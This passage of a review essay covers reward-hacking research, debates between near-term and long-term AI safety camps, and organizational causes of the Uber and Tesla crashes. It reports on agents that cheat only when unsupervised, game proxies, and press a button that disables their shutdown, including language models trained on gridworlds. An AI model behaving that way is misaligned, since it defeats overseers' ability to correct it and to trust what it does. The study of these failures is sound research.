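The visible reward therefore favors an agent that behaves well only under supervision. If the agent couldn't tell whether anyone was watching, the shortcut would average 32 points and the detour 41, so it would do better to take the detour every time. The detour would still score higher if random inspections took place in just over a fifth of the rounds. Leike and colleagues suggested unpredictable inspections as a possible remedy. They compared the problem to the diesel cars that ran differently during emissions tests, and to Bostrom's treacherous turn. The comparison with Bostrom is loose, because this agent learns to cheat from many unpunished shortcuts, whereas Bostrom's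 machine works out in advance that it should wait.

Another world is a simplified version of CoastRunners. The agent should sail clockwise around a small track, and it gets 3 points whenever it enters an arrow square in the right direction. The hidden score counts clockwise progress and subtracts any movement backward. An agent that steps onto an arrow and back off gains 3 points and loses 2 for the steps, so it earns 1 point every two moves, or 50 in a round of 100 moves. Sailing clockwise laps for the whole round earns the same amount, so the reward gives the agent no reason to prefer racing.

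Leike and colleagues trained two learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each world. Both learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent and to go back and forth on the track. In a world where the agent was supposed to water tomatoes, each put a bucket over its head, which made every plant look watered. In a world with a box in the way, both pushed the box somewhere they couldn't move it back from.

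A2C and Rainbow behaved differently in a test environment with an off switch. The agent has to cross a square that shuts it down half the time, but it can first take a detour to press a button that disables the shutdown. A2C learned to press the button and Rainbow did not. Theory had predicted this from how each algorithm learns, although the researchers had to adjust Rainbow slightly to get the result. An agent's behavior under a bad reward therefore depends partly on its learning algorithm.

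Both agents also did badly on some robustness problems. After learning to cross a bridge over lava, they averaged −72.5 and −78.5 points when the bridge moved by one square, and sometimes ran straight into the lava. Leike and colleagues still thought specification problems should come first, because training rewards an agent for becoming more robust but not for correcting a faulty objective.

These tests can seem unfair, because the agent can't see R* and has no way of knowing that the bucket is a trick rather than a working sprinkler. Leike and colleagues accepted that their agents had no means of solving such problems, but replied that real designers also leave things out and want a machine to follow the spirit of their instructions. That is a good reason to build the tests, but agents with no means of solving them were almost certain to fail. The failures show that maximizing a faulty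 reward is not enough, but they are little evidence of how often real rewards are faulty.

### A public list of loopholes

In April 2018 Victoria Krakovna, one of the researchers behind the gridworlds, published a list of 30 real examples of specification gaming, a synonym for reward hacking, and invited readers to add more. The list had grown to about 60 by the time *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) appeared. In one example, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one but earned reward for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block upside down. Another agent, trained on human ratings of how well it grasped an object, hovered its hand between the object and the camera so that it seemed to be holding the object. A simulated robot that was meant to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground.

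Some of the cases came from earlier collections, including *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), which gathered and fact-checked first-hand accounts from researchers who use programs that imitate natural selection. Such stories had mostly circulated by word of mouth because they rarely fit into a scientific paper.

The list is good evidence that reward hacking happens in many kinds of systems and that the loopholes vary a great deal. After reading 50 examples, it is harder to argue that the designers should simply have closed the loopholes. But the list can't be used to estimate how often reward hacking happens, because people submitted cases that surprised them and Krakovna kept those that fit the definition. Nobody counted the agents that did what their designers wanted, or the dull failures that went unreported. The list could also grow every year just because more people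 were training agents and had heard of it.

Anecdotes have misled other sciences. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and the story was widely repeated. When another researcher, Herb Terrace, recorded and counted everything his own chimpanzee signed, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting it. The paper criticizes later research on deceptive AI, but its advice also applies here. Researchers who report an anecdote should also report how often the behavior occurred and under what conditions. Specification gaming is harder to misread than sign language, because the reward is written down and anyone can check that the upside-down block satisfied it.

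The list also had no case of wireheading, in which a system takes control of its own reward, so Krakovna and colleagues could describe it only as a hypothetical. They suggested that the same mistake in a reward could do more damage as algorithms improve, because a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one misses.

### Stronger agents and sudden shifts

To test that suggestion, researchers had to keep the mistake the same and vary the agent. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt did this in four simulations for *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). Agents controlled cars in traffic, set social-distancing rules during an epidemic in a city modeled on Austin, Texas, gave insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, and flew a plane in the Atari game Riverraid.

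The researchers wrote nine faulty proxies for these tasks. Some included the right concerns but weighted them wrongly, for instance by penalizing sharp acceleration too little. Others replaced one measure with another, such as average commuting time with average speed, or measured only part of the system, such as speeds near one junction. The researchers trained agents on the proxies and then scored the agents on the true reward.

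They varied capability mainly by increasing the size of the agent's neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000. To check that size wasn't the only thing that mattered, they also trained the Riverraid agent for longer, let the cars control their acceleration more finely, and gave the epidemic agent more test results. In each check, the true reward tended to fall as the agent's capability increased, though in Riverraid the reward first rose.

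With five of the nine proxies, larger networks got less true reward. In four of these cases, the fall was sudden and came with a change in the agent's behavior. Pan and colleagues called these shifts phase transitions, after abrupt changes in physics such as water freezing.

The clearest example involved cars joining a highway from a ramp. The true goal was short commutes, and the proxy was average speed. Smaller networks merged their cars into the traffic, which slowed the other drivers slightly. Larger networks kept their cars stopped on the ramp.

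Some invented figures show why staying on the ramp scores well when the reward is average speed. Suppose nine cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp, and each has 10 kilometers to go. If the tenth car merges, all ten travel at 50 kilometers an hour and arrive in 12 minutes. If it stays on the ramp, the other nine travel at 60 and arrive in 10 minutes. The average speed rises from 50 to 54, even counting the stationary car as zero. After an hour, though, the tenth driver is still on the ramp, and the average journey time is already 15 minutes. The reward always had this flaw, but an engineer who tested only the smaller networks would have seen cars merging normally.

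A traffic planner who had watched only human drivers would have had good reason to choose average speed as a proxy. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) looked at cars that drove roughly as people do and found that higher speeds went with shorter commutes. In most of the simulations the proxy and the true reward rose and fell together, but in the traffic simulation Pan and colleagues found that they moved in opposite directions when their agents drove. The relationship broke down when an agent began doing something that human drivers hardly ever do.

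Four of the nine proxies caused no such decline as the networks grew. In Riverraid, for example, one proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so they scored more points in the ordinary game.

Whether some of the cases count as harmful also depends on what the researchers chose as the true reward. The diabetes agent's proxy was the patient's medical risk, and its true reward was the cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin, and at about $0.32 a unit the extra insulin cost more than the emergency visits it prevented. Many patients would be happy with lower risk at a higher cost. The highway case is more convincing because commuters don't want to be left on the ramp.

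Pan and colleagues concluded that engineers can't rely on trends in weaker systems to predict how stronger ones will behave. They also tried to detect bad agents automatically by comparing each agent's actions with those of an agent that people had already approved. They scored each detector by how often it rated a bad agent as more suspicious than a good one, so guessing would score 50%. Every detector they reported scored below 60% on at least one task. On the highway case described above, one scored 52.7% and another 71.4%, so better detectors may be possible.

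### The gridworlds return as text

All these agents began with no knowledge of the world, but a language model has read a vast amount of text and may be able to guess what a designer wants. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (June 2026), Çağatan and Zhao turned the gridworlds into text to see whether this made a difference. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini and the Instruct and Thinking versions of the Chinese model Qwen3-235B. Stronger models were available by then. The prompt showed the grid, the model's own symbol, its recent moves and the four directions it could choose, but did not mention any goal, reward or rule.

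Without any training on the task, all four models scored much higher on visible reward than on hidden performance in the absent-supervisor world. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 visible points and 13.39 hidden ones, and Qwen3 Thinking averaged 25.80 and 12.30. Çağatan and Zhao call this specification gaming, which fits the scores, but it's doubtful that the models were exploiting anything, because nobody had told them that the square was forbidden. They took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, and their scores are close to the 32 visible and 17 hidden points that an agent would get by always taking it.

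Results on the boat track were more varied. GPT-5-mini got stuck stepping on and off one arrow, and continued even after writing in its reasoning that it was going back and forth. Qwen3 Thinking completed proper laps and scored 48.42 on hidden performance, close to the maximum. Qwen3 Instruct scored −9.06. When the researchers told it to complete laps, its score rose to 21.96, closing just over half the gap with Qwen3 Thinking. The improvement suggests that much of the original failure came from not being told to complete laps, though Çağatan and Zhao stress the part of the gap that remained.

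A good score could also be misleading. In the world with the off switch, Qwen3 Thinking earned a hidden score of 41.27 by moving straight onto the square that could shut it down. In its reasoning, it misidentified the square as an item to collect.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained four smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on the visible reward. This is stronger evidence because they could compare the same models before and after training. Before training, the models scored very badly on both measures, and the visible reward was not consistently the higher of the two. The table gives results for the largest model, with the post-training figures rounded. They stopped these runs before the scores had fully settled.

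| World | Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent supervisor | Visible reward | −62.5 | about 40 |
| Absent supervisor | Hidden score | −62.5 | about 25 |
| Boat track | Visible reward | −35.2 | about 22 |
| Boat track | Hidden score | −28.7 | about 0 |

Training therefore opened a gap by raising the visible reward more than the hidden score. The models improved on both measures, unlike Pan and colleagues' larger networks, whose true reward fell. In the absent-supervisor world, the 14-billion-parameter model scored close to the 44 and 29 points of an agent that takes the shortcut only when unwatched. On the boat track, the same model moved back and forth.

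Çağatan and Zhao attribute the cheating to too little exploration. The models understood the grid well enough to find a decent strategy immediately, so they never tried the safe one. The researchers rewarded individual steps more precisely, prompted the models to explore, showed them more of their past moves and encouraged more random choices, but none of these changes eliminated the cheating.

Insufficient exploration can't fully explain this behavior, though. Even an agent that had tried every route would earn more visible reward by taking the shortcut when unwatched, and completing laps earns no more reward than going back and forth. Agents could therefore explore thoroughly and still settle on the same behavior.

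Training fixed the lava problem. The models began with strongly negative scores and learned to cross safely after the surroundings changed, as one would expect from Leike and colleagues' argument about robustness. But even a correct objective didn't always help. In a world where the agent had to reach a goal without touching water, most of the models learned to walk into the water because ending the episode quickly lost them fewer points than wandering around.

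### How far the shared cause extends

These experiments support the claim that small and large accidents fit one description, but a broad description can easily cover both. The boat-race agent is now *Incident 65* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of AI failures, where an automatic classifier filed it under "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". Bostrom's superintelligence would fit the same category. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking more strictly. The proxy must track the true reward under some ordinary pattern of behavior, and maximizing the proxy must leave the true reward lower than that behavior did. Their definition fits the traffic, epidemic and diabetes simulations, a language model trained on human ratings, and a gridworld.

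The more informative result concerns the claim that one feature of training causes both small and large failures. In the absent-supervisor world, A2C and Rainbow took the shortcut when it went unpunished and avoided it when it didn't. The agent and the grid were the same, and only the reward and the sign of the supervisor's presence differed. This is good evidence that a faulty reward causes small failures. Pan and colleagues add that the same fault can do more harm in a stronger agent. But their largest network was tiny by later standards, and the worst outcome was a simulated traffic jam. Extending the result to a catastrophe requires extrapolating from trends, and the sudden shifts they found are a reason to distrust such extrapolation in either direction.

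None of these experiments tested whether learning a small failure makes a worse one more likely in the same system. Leike and colleagues trained their agents on each world separately, so an agent that had learned to wear the bucket had no other task in which to cheat.

Some evidence suggests that one remedy can work across several tasks. Laidlaw and colleagues penalized agents for reaching situations that an existing, acceptable agent would rarely get into, such as a car parked indefinitely on a ramp. The penalty improved the true reward in all of their environments and generally worked better than the usual method, which compares individual actions. But it needs acceptable behavior to start from, which the Qwen2.5 models lacked in the gridworlds before training. A system meant to do things no person or machine has done before would also have little existing behavior to stay close to.

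## 2018 to 2021: proposals to join near-term and long-term work

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gave engineers in both camps a list of experiments, but much of the dispute was about where attention, money and political effort should go. Between 2018 and 2021 several researchers tried to settle it. Most of their proposals required less agreement between the two groups than the 2016 paper had, because people can cooperate without agreeing that small and large accidents share causes.

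Krakovna (2018), in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, considered whether worry about superintelligence takes money or people away from work on present systems, and found little competition for either. Donors such as Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project cared specifically about advanced AI and probably wouldn't have paid for work that didn't apply to it. Some money for long-term safety had even gone to present-day issues, since the Future of Life Institute's first grants included studies of AI's current economic and legal effects. As for people, the long-term field was still very small, and someone who cares most about social justice is unlikely to give up studying biased algorithms to join it.

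Krakovna treated media attention differently. She thought most articles about advanced AI were alarmist and had done the subject more harm than good, and she would have been happy for journalists to drop superintelligence altogether and cover present systems. This was a large concession from a researcher who worked on the long-term problem. Such coverage would have given Crawford much of what she wanted from newspapers.

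Krakovna gave no figures, though, and the point about talent holds only while the long-term field stays small. The list of resources also leaves out policymakers' time, which was part of Ng's complaint. Legislatures can hold only a limited number of hearings, and donations can't increase that number.

Krakovna also named two technical problems that matter for both present and future systems: interpretability, or working out why a model gives the answers it does, and adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model misjudge them. Krakovna wanted more people to study both problems in current systems while checking that their methods would still work on more advanced ones.

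### Common interests and common projects

Baum called the two camps "presentists" and "futurists" and noted that neither was united. Some futurists feared for future generations, but others wanted to build a machine with general intelligence because that was their field's grand scientific goal. Some presentists, like Crawford, worried about harm to society. Many others worked on existing systems because those could be tested, and because the field's early predictions of human-level machines had failed so badly that discussing such machines could damage a researcher's reputation.

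Baum therefore proposed a new division between "intellectualists", who develop AI for its own sake, and "societalists", who develop it for its effects on society. Societalists include both people who worry about sentencing software and people who worry about extinction. To show how the new dispute would sound, Baum rewrote a passage of Crawford's op-ed. In his version, celebrating AI as an intellectual triumph is the distraction, and superintelligence is among the serious issues.

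Crawford could hardly have accepted the rewrite, because the op-ed criticized people who did care about society but, in Crawford's view, worried about the wrong thing. Baum accepted that societalists would keep disagreeing about priorities and compared this to ordinary politics, where people bargain and look for overlapping interests. That may be realistic, but it doesn't resolve the original disagreement when two societalists want the same grant.

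The practical part of Baum's proposal is stronger. It begins with persuading more AI researchers to care about the effects of their work. Baum advised starting with near-term issues because researchers are easier to persuade about those. If the habit lasts long enough, researchers will have it when today's distant problems become current. Some may also start to think about ethics and come to care about future generations, as many futurists did.

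Baum expected near-term policy to help in a similar way. Writing rules for existing AI teaches lawyers and officials about the technology and creates government jobs for people who understand it. The rules might also outlast the technology if lawmakers phrase them generally, for example by telling developers to choose the design that benefits society more. Courts would struggle to apply a rule that general.

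The remaining project was technical research that Baum called "timeless", meaning useful for AI of any period, and his example was "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". He relied on the joint interview with Conn, in which Amodei treated the distinction between near-term and long-term as unnecessary for these problems. But Amodei had helped write the paper, and the praise from both camps shows only that both thought the research was worth doing. Nobody had yet shown that a remedy developed on a weak system would work on a strong one.

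Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argued that it was a mistake to see the two sets of issues as disconnected. They said people focused on the long term had reason to look at the present because research directions, policies and collaborations developed now could significantly affect what happens much later. People working on immediate problems, in turn, could use the long-term side's big-picture forecasting and contingency planning.

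For example, if most laboratories settle on one way of training systems, later safety researchers will have to work with it. A regulator set up to check software for bias will already have staff and legal powers when stronger systems arrive. If researchers from rival countries write a privacy standard together, they will know whom to call in an emergency. Someone drafting that standard would also benefit from asking what a system ten years from now could infer from the same data.

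Early choices can constrain later ones even when nobody intends it. For example, much of the world's railway network still has the track width of horse-drawn coal wagons. This gives long-term researchers a reason to pay attention to present policy, but such influence can do harm as easily as good, so its existence doesn't show which policy they should support.

### Four dimensions in place of two labels

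Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the labels themselves were causing trouble, because each bundled several questions together. They separated four:

- **Capabilities:** whether to study current systems or much more advanced ones.
- **Impacts:** whether to study immediate effects on society or effects much further in the future.
- **Certainty:** whether to study issues that people understand fairly well or more speculative ones.
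- **Extremity:** whether to study harm at every scale or give priority to the largest.

Each is a matter of degree. The first two are possible meanings of "near-term" and "long-term". The other two are closer to motives, since people often choose a subject because they can be sure of it or because the stakes are enormous. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggested that the tension between those motives may be a central cause of the divide, because the most extreme risks tend to be the most speculative.

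Three issues show what a two-way split hides. The placements are rough, and people could reasonably dispute them.

| | Biased courtroom software | Changing norms about personal data | A superintelligence with a faulty goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Current | Current | Far more advanced |
| Impacts | Immediate, perhaps also lasting | Over decades | Permanent |
| Certainty | Fairly high | Low | Low |
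| Extremity | Severe for the defendants | Possibly whole societies | Possibly all of humanity |

Most people would call the courtroom software near-term and the superintelligence long-term. The issue in the middle column fits neither label. It looks near-term because companies already collect the data with existing systems, but the worry is about what people will come to accept over a generation, which is uncertain and could affect everybody. Researchers who study only present harm may overlook it because little has happened yet, and those who study only advanced AI may do so because the technology is ordinary. Prunkl and Whittlestone feared that the research community was neglecting such questions for this reason.

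They also classified research groups by the capabilities and impacts they studied. The AI Now Institute, which Crawford had co-founded, worked mostly on the immediate effects of current systems. The Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, usually considered a long-term group, studied the distant effects of systems at every level of capability. The two groups therefore studied more of the same technology than their labels suggest.

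The dimensions also explain how Etzioni and Bostrom talked past each other. Etzioni's survey of experts was evidence about timing, but Bostrom's argument was about extremity. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the picture of two opposed camps had encouraged each man to make false assumptions about the other's view. Etzioni treated a distant date as a refutation, which assumes that people who feared superintelligence expected it soon.

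Setting aside the question of dates, people still disagree about tractability and importance. They can look for evidence on tractability, for instance by checking whether early research on other technologies proved useful once those technologies arrived. Importance is harder to settle, because it depends partly on whether people owe more to those alive now, or to the worst off, than to those who might live later. A better vocabulary can help people see that they disagree about this, but it can't resolve the disagreement.

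"Long-term" is still ambiguous after the split. It can mean the decades that changes in privacy norms might last, or it can mean all future generations, as it does for someone who accepts Bostrom's ethical premise. That person may consider a harm that fades within a century short-lived.

The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* recommends filling the gap between the two with research on the next 5 to 15 years. It bases this on the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people can't predict a new technology's effects early on, and by the time the effects are clear it is often too late to change them. Near-term work tends to react to scandals, such as racial bias in software for parole decisions, while long-term work is often too abstract to guide product decisions. Problems such as machine learning in critical infrastructure, where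 an accident could kill many people, fall in between. The recommendation is sensible if AI develops steadily enough for people to foresee its uses that far ahead, but a sudden jump in capability would make planning much harder.

### Agreeing on a policy and leaving the reasons open

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) starts from the assumption that policymakers listen more to a community that acts together. Stix and Maas borrowed a principle from constitutional law, the incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on what to do and set aside their dispute about why. For example, two neighbors might both petition for a lower speed limit, one to protect children and the other to reduce noise. Stix and Maas recommended such agreements when a dispute looks unlikely to end soon and a practical problem is urgent. They credited them with making the Universal Declaration of Human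 Rights possible.

Stix and Maas supported their case with three episodes from the history of other technologies. In the early 2000s, researchers in nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at very small scales, disagreed bitterly in public. The dispute peaked in a 2003 debate between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley, and media coverage turned uncertain questions into two irreconcilable positions. Stix and Maas thought the field had missed a chance to involve politicians in developing the technology responsibly.

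Biologists did better with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Many people feared it would create new infectious diseases. In 1975 scientists and lawyers met at Asilomar, in California, to set shared standards. Their openness helped inform the public and policymakers.

The third case is missile defense. In the 1950s and 1960s, technical and social scientists worked together to oppose systems for shooting down ballistic missiles. They kept to a few concrete policy goals, built links with officials and with Soviet scientists, and changed how policymakers thought about nuclear deterrence. Their work helped lead to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

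Three chosen cases can't show how much unity contributed to the results. They are some evidence that a community should act together, but little evidence that it can do so while its members disagree about the reasons. The biologists at Asilomar were largely worried about the same hazards, and the opponents of missile defense shared a theory of deterrence. The human rights declaration is a better precedent for acting together despite such disagreement.

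Stix and Maas suggested four areas where near-term and long-term researchers could agree. One was norms for publishing research that others might misuse. A near-term researcher may fear that criminals will use a language model to spread disinformation, and a long-term researcher may fear that open publication will one day release something far more dangerous, but both can ask scientists to consider the risks before they publish. Another area was the regulation of military AI, on which people from both groups had already campaigned together. The other two were protecting public debate from disinformation and limiting systems that shape what people believe and want. Near-term researchers might worry that companies will use such systems to manipulate customers, and long-term researchers that a government will use them to fix its values in place forever.

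Stix and Maas acknowledged that such agreements have drawbacks. An agreement can break when circumstances change, as the neighbors' agreement would if quiet electric cars replaced noisy ones. It can also end a debate too early, when more discussion would have led both sides to a better policy. And people may agree only on a phrase. Stix and Maas contrasted a certification scheme that requires particular safety tests with a statement that developers "should ensure responsible AI development". The statement would be easy to sign, but it would commit nobody to anything and would make the remaining disagreements harder to discuss.

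### Which proposals need a shared mechanism

While listing possible reasons for the divide, Stix and Maas raised the question at the center of the 2016 paper. They asked whether the failures researchers observe in present systems are "small-scale proof-of-concepts" of later problems in giving AI the right values, or whether that extrapolation is unwarranted. They didn't answer the question, and an incompletely theorized agreement is meant to let people proceed without an answer. Much of what the other researchers proposed can also proceed without one.

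| Proposal | What the two groups would share | If small and large failures have different causes |
|---|---|---|
| Krakovna | Concern for social effects, and research on interpretability and adversarial examples | The concern still helps both, but the research may not |
| Baum | Norms, policy expertise and "timeless" research | Norms and expertise still help both, but the research may not be timeless |
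| Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh | Research directions, policies, collaborations and forecasts | Early choices still affect later ones |
| Prunkl and Whittlestone | A more precise vocabulary | Nothing changes |
| Stix and Maas | Particular policies | Most policies survive, but those that rely on tests may not |

Krakovna's main argument doesn't depend on the claim that small and large accidents share causes. Donors who care only about superintelligence don't take resources away from research on bias, whatever causes either problem. People also carry norms, institutions and collaborations from one period to the next. A regulator with experience of present systems may help even with an entirely new kind of failure.

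Baum's "timeless" research can serve its purpose only if a remedy that works on a present system also works on a far stronger one. Even if accidents in both systems had the same cause, the remedy might not work on both. Similarly, an interpretability method could explain a small model correctly but mislead people about a large one. Krakovna acknowledged the problem with the advice to keep more advanced systems in mind, but in 2018 nobody had such systems to check results against.

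The certification scheme is a harder case, because it looks like a policy that both groups could support for their own reasons. Suppose a law requires developers to test whether a model cheats on simple tasks, and forbids the sale of any model that does. A near-term advocate gets the intended benefit of fewer cheating products. A long-term advocate gains only if models that pass are also less likely to do something catastrophic. If they aren't, the law may leave that person worse off, because officials will take the certificate as reassurance. The two advocates therefore need to agree on what the test measures, even if they support the law for different reasons.

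The dimensions that Prunkl and Whittlestone distinguished also show how narrow the shared-mechanism claim is. The claim is about how failures at one level of capability compare with failures at another. It doesn't cover how long the effects of a current system will last, so we can't use it to decide whether biased sentencing or lost privacy matters in the long run.

### Two fields that still worked apart

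By the 2020s people usually called the two camps AI ethics and AI safety, and the public disputes between them grew sharper after 2023. Roytburg and Miller measured how often researchers worked across the two in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025). They collected 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used keywords to label each author's work. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field.

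That figure makes the division look cleaner than it is, because 51% of those authors had used terms from both keyword lists. The researchers also traced chains of co-authors. Within five steps, these chains connected 16.9% of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when they assigned the labels at random, so the gap is real but not huge. Roytburg and Miller warned that a few people held the fields together, since the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the two fields. With random labels the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this dependence comes from the general shape of the network.

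Co-authorship can't show whether AI ethics and AI safety researchers were working on the same problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, analyzed the content of 3,555 papers, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from safety research. A language model scored how far each paper discussed the other field's positions and how far it combined the two fields' ideas, and the researchers checked 272 of the papers themselves. They classed 95.4% of the full set as disengaged. Only 59 papers both engaged with the other field and combined its concerns with their own.

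A high rate of disengagement isn't surprising in itself, because most papers in any subject don't discuss the neighboring one. The researchers did not compare the rate with that of another pair of fields. The scoring also took judgment. The researchers' scores at first agreed only moderately with the model's, and agreement improved after the researchers read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores.

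The 59 bridging papers connected the two fields most directly over the values an AI system should follow. About 25% dealt with learning or modeling rewards, and 31% with moral reasoning, compared with roughly 10% of the disengaged papers in each case. These papers typically applied a safety method to an ethical question, such as whose values a system should learn. None of the 59 addressed robustness, compared with about a fifth of the disengaged papers, which suggests that technical accident problems had not connected the fields as Baum had hoped.

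This doesn't show that small and large accidents have different causes, because two fields can study the same cause without reading each other's work. Something like this may have happened with distributional shift, one of the five problems from 2016. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found it in both literatures, but safety researchers mostly measured how much worse a system performed in new conditions, while ethics researchers asked whether it stayed fair. Safety researchers still did almost all the work on unsafe exploration and tampering with rewards.

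## From 2019: the objection that accidents come from organizations as well as models

A direct critique of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also came from Crawford's AI Now Institute. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) asked whether the problems listed in the 2016 paper describe how real systems fail. Their short workshop paper appeared online in January 2024, but the newest work it cites is from 2020. They concluded that the technical vocabulary covers only part of what goes wrong, and that much of the rest comes from how companies build, test and supervise their systems.

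Raji and Dobbe examined three of the five problems: safe exploration, negative side effects and scalable oversight. For each, they found real cases that seemed to fit the 2016 definition, then looked for causes the definition leaves out. Because they picked the cases themselves, this method can show that such causes exist but not how common they are.

### Two fatal crashes

Raji and Dobbe classified two car crashes as safe exploration problems because the companies involved were using public roads to gather data and improve their software. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated both crashes.

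On the evening of March 18, 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away. The software repeatedly switched her label between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and never labeled her a pedestrian. It predicted an object's path partly from its past positions, but discarded those positions every time the label changed, so after each change it usually treated her as a new, stationary object. When a label lasted long enough, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane. Its designers had also not programmed it to predict that a pedestrian might cross the road away from a crosswalk.

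The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in an emergency, in case of a false alarm, and then to brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. By then hard braking couldn't prevent it, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. It hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour.

Uber relied on the person in the driver's seat to handle emergencies. She was streaming a television show on her phone and had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start braking in time.

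About five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let it put more cars on the road. A camera filmed each operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed hers. The division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department. Its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management.

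Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking. The NTSB report has mundane reasons for the lack of automatic braking: Uber's radar might have interfered with Volvo's, and Uber's own system produced false alarms. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had instead connected the lack of braking to engineers' worries about impressing a new chief executive.

The other crash involved a driver's own car, a Tesla Model S. In May 2016, near Williston, Florida, it was traveling at 74 miles per hour on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when a truck turned left across its path. The car went under the trailer and the driver died. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) explains that Tesla had designed the automatic braking to recognize vehicles ahead in the same lane, not vehicles crossing it. None of the manufacturers that regulators contacted had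 designed automatic braking for crossing traffic at the time.

The two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds. But during the 37 minutes of the trip that Autopilot was on, the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed seven warnings and kept steering. Tesla's manual told owners to use the steering feature only on roads with entry and exit ramps, which this road did not have. The car already used map data to identify the type of road and set its maximum speed, so Tesla could have used the same data to restrict Autopilot.

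| | Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Tesla, Williston, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical fault | The software discarded the pedestrian's past positions and couldn't predict her path | The automatic braking was not designed to recognize crossing traffic |
| Probable cause, according to the NTSB | The operator failed to watch the road because of her phone | The truck driver failed to yield, and the car's driver was inattentive because he relied too much on the automation |
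| Contributing factors, according to the NTSB | Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of safeguards against complacency, all due to its safety culture; the impaired pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk; Arizona's weak oversight of testing | A design that let the driver disengage for long periods and ignore Tesla's instructions |

Raji and Dobbe overstated some of this. They wrote that the NTSB had declared Uber's safety culture the official cause of the crash, when it was a contributing factor. They left out the truck driver in Florida. They also described the Tesla driver as terrified in the final moments, although investigators found no sign that he knew a crash was coming. Their main point still holds, because neither probable cause is a fault in the software and both lists of contributing factors include company decisions.

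Still, a probable cause is a judgment about which part of a chain of events to emphasize. When Uber simulated the Tempe crash with software from six months later, the car identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. Better software could have saved her despite the distracted operator, though an attentive operator could probably have saved her too, even with the faulty software. Since either change could have prevented her death, it makes little sense to ask whether the crash was technical or organizational.

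The crash also fits safe exploration only loosely because, unlike the robot helicopter in the 2016 paper, the car wasn't trying out actions to learn from their results. Distributional shift fits no better, because conditions were familiar. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators regularly met people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber trained the operators to deal with such pedestrians but had not equipped the software to expect them.

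### Netflix and Watson

Raji and Dobbe's example of negative side effects was the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations. Netflix gave contestants customers' records, and some customers sued because this exposed private information. They had grounds to sue because US law protects video records unusually well. Raji and Dobbe doubted that Netflix would have compromised without that law, and noted that companies had done little about harms with less legal risk, such as screen addiction.

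This differs from the robot that breaks a vase while carrying a box, because the robot's owner doesn't want the vase broken and would gladly pay for a solution. When the harm falls on somebody else, a company may know about it and go ahead anyway. The 2016 definition of an accident requires the harm to be unexpected, so it excludes this case. The case therefore shows how much the definition leaves out more than it serves as a counterexample.

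Raji and Dobbe also described harms that occur before anyone uses a system. Developers of face recognition need millions of images of faces, often collected without permission, and poorly paid workers label disturbing images. Training also uses a great deal of energy. A penalty on what the finished system does to its surroundings would not reduce any of these harms.

Raji and Dobbe illustrated the problem of scalable oversight with the Oncology Expert Advisor, a tool for choosing cancer treatments that the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston developed with IBM's Watson software. Good care is hard to measure, so developers train such tools on something easier to measure. According to Raji and Dobbe, privacy laws kept Watson from using patient records, and it relied on guidelines and journal articles instead. They cited a cancer drug that regulators approved in 2018 based on results from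 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations.

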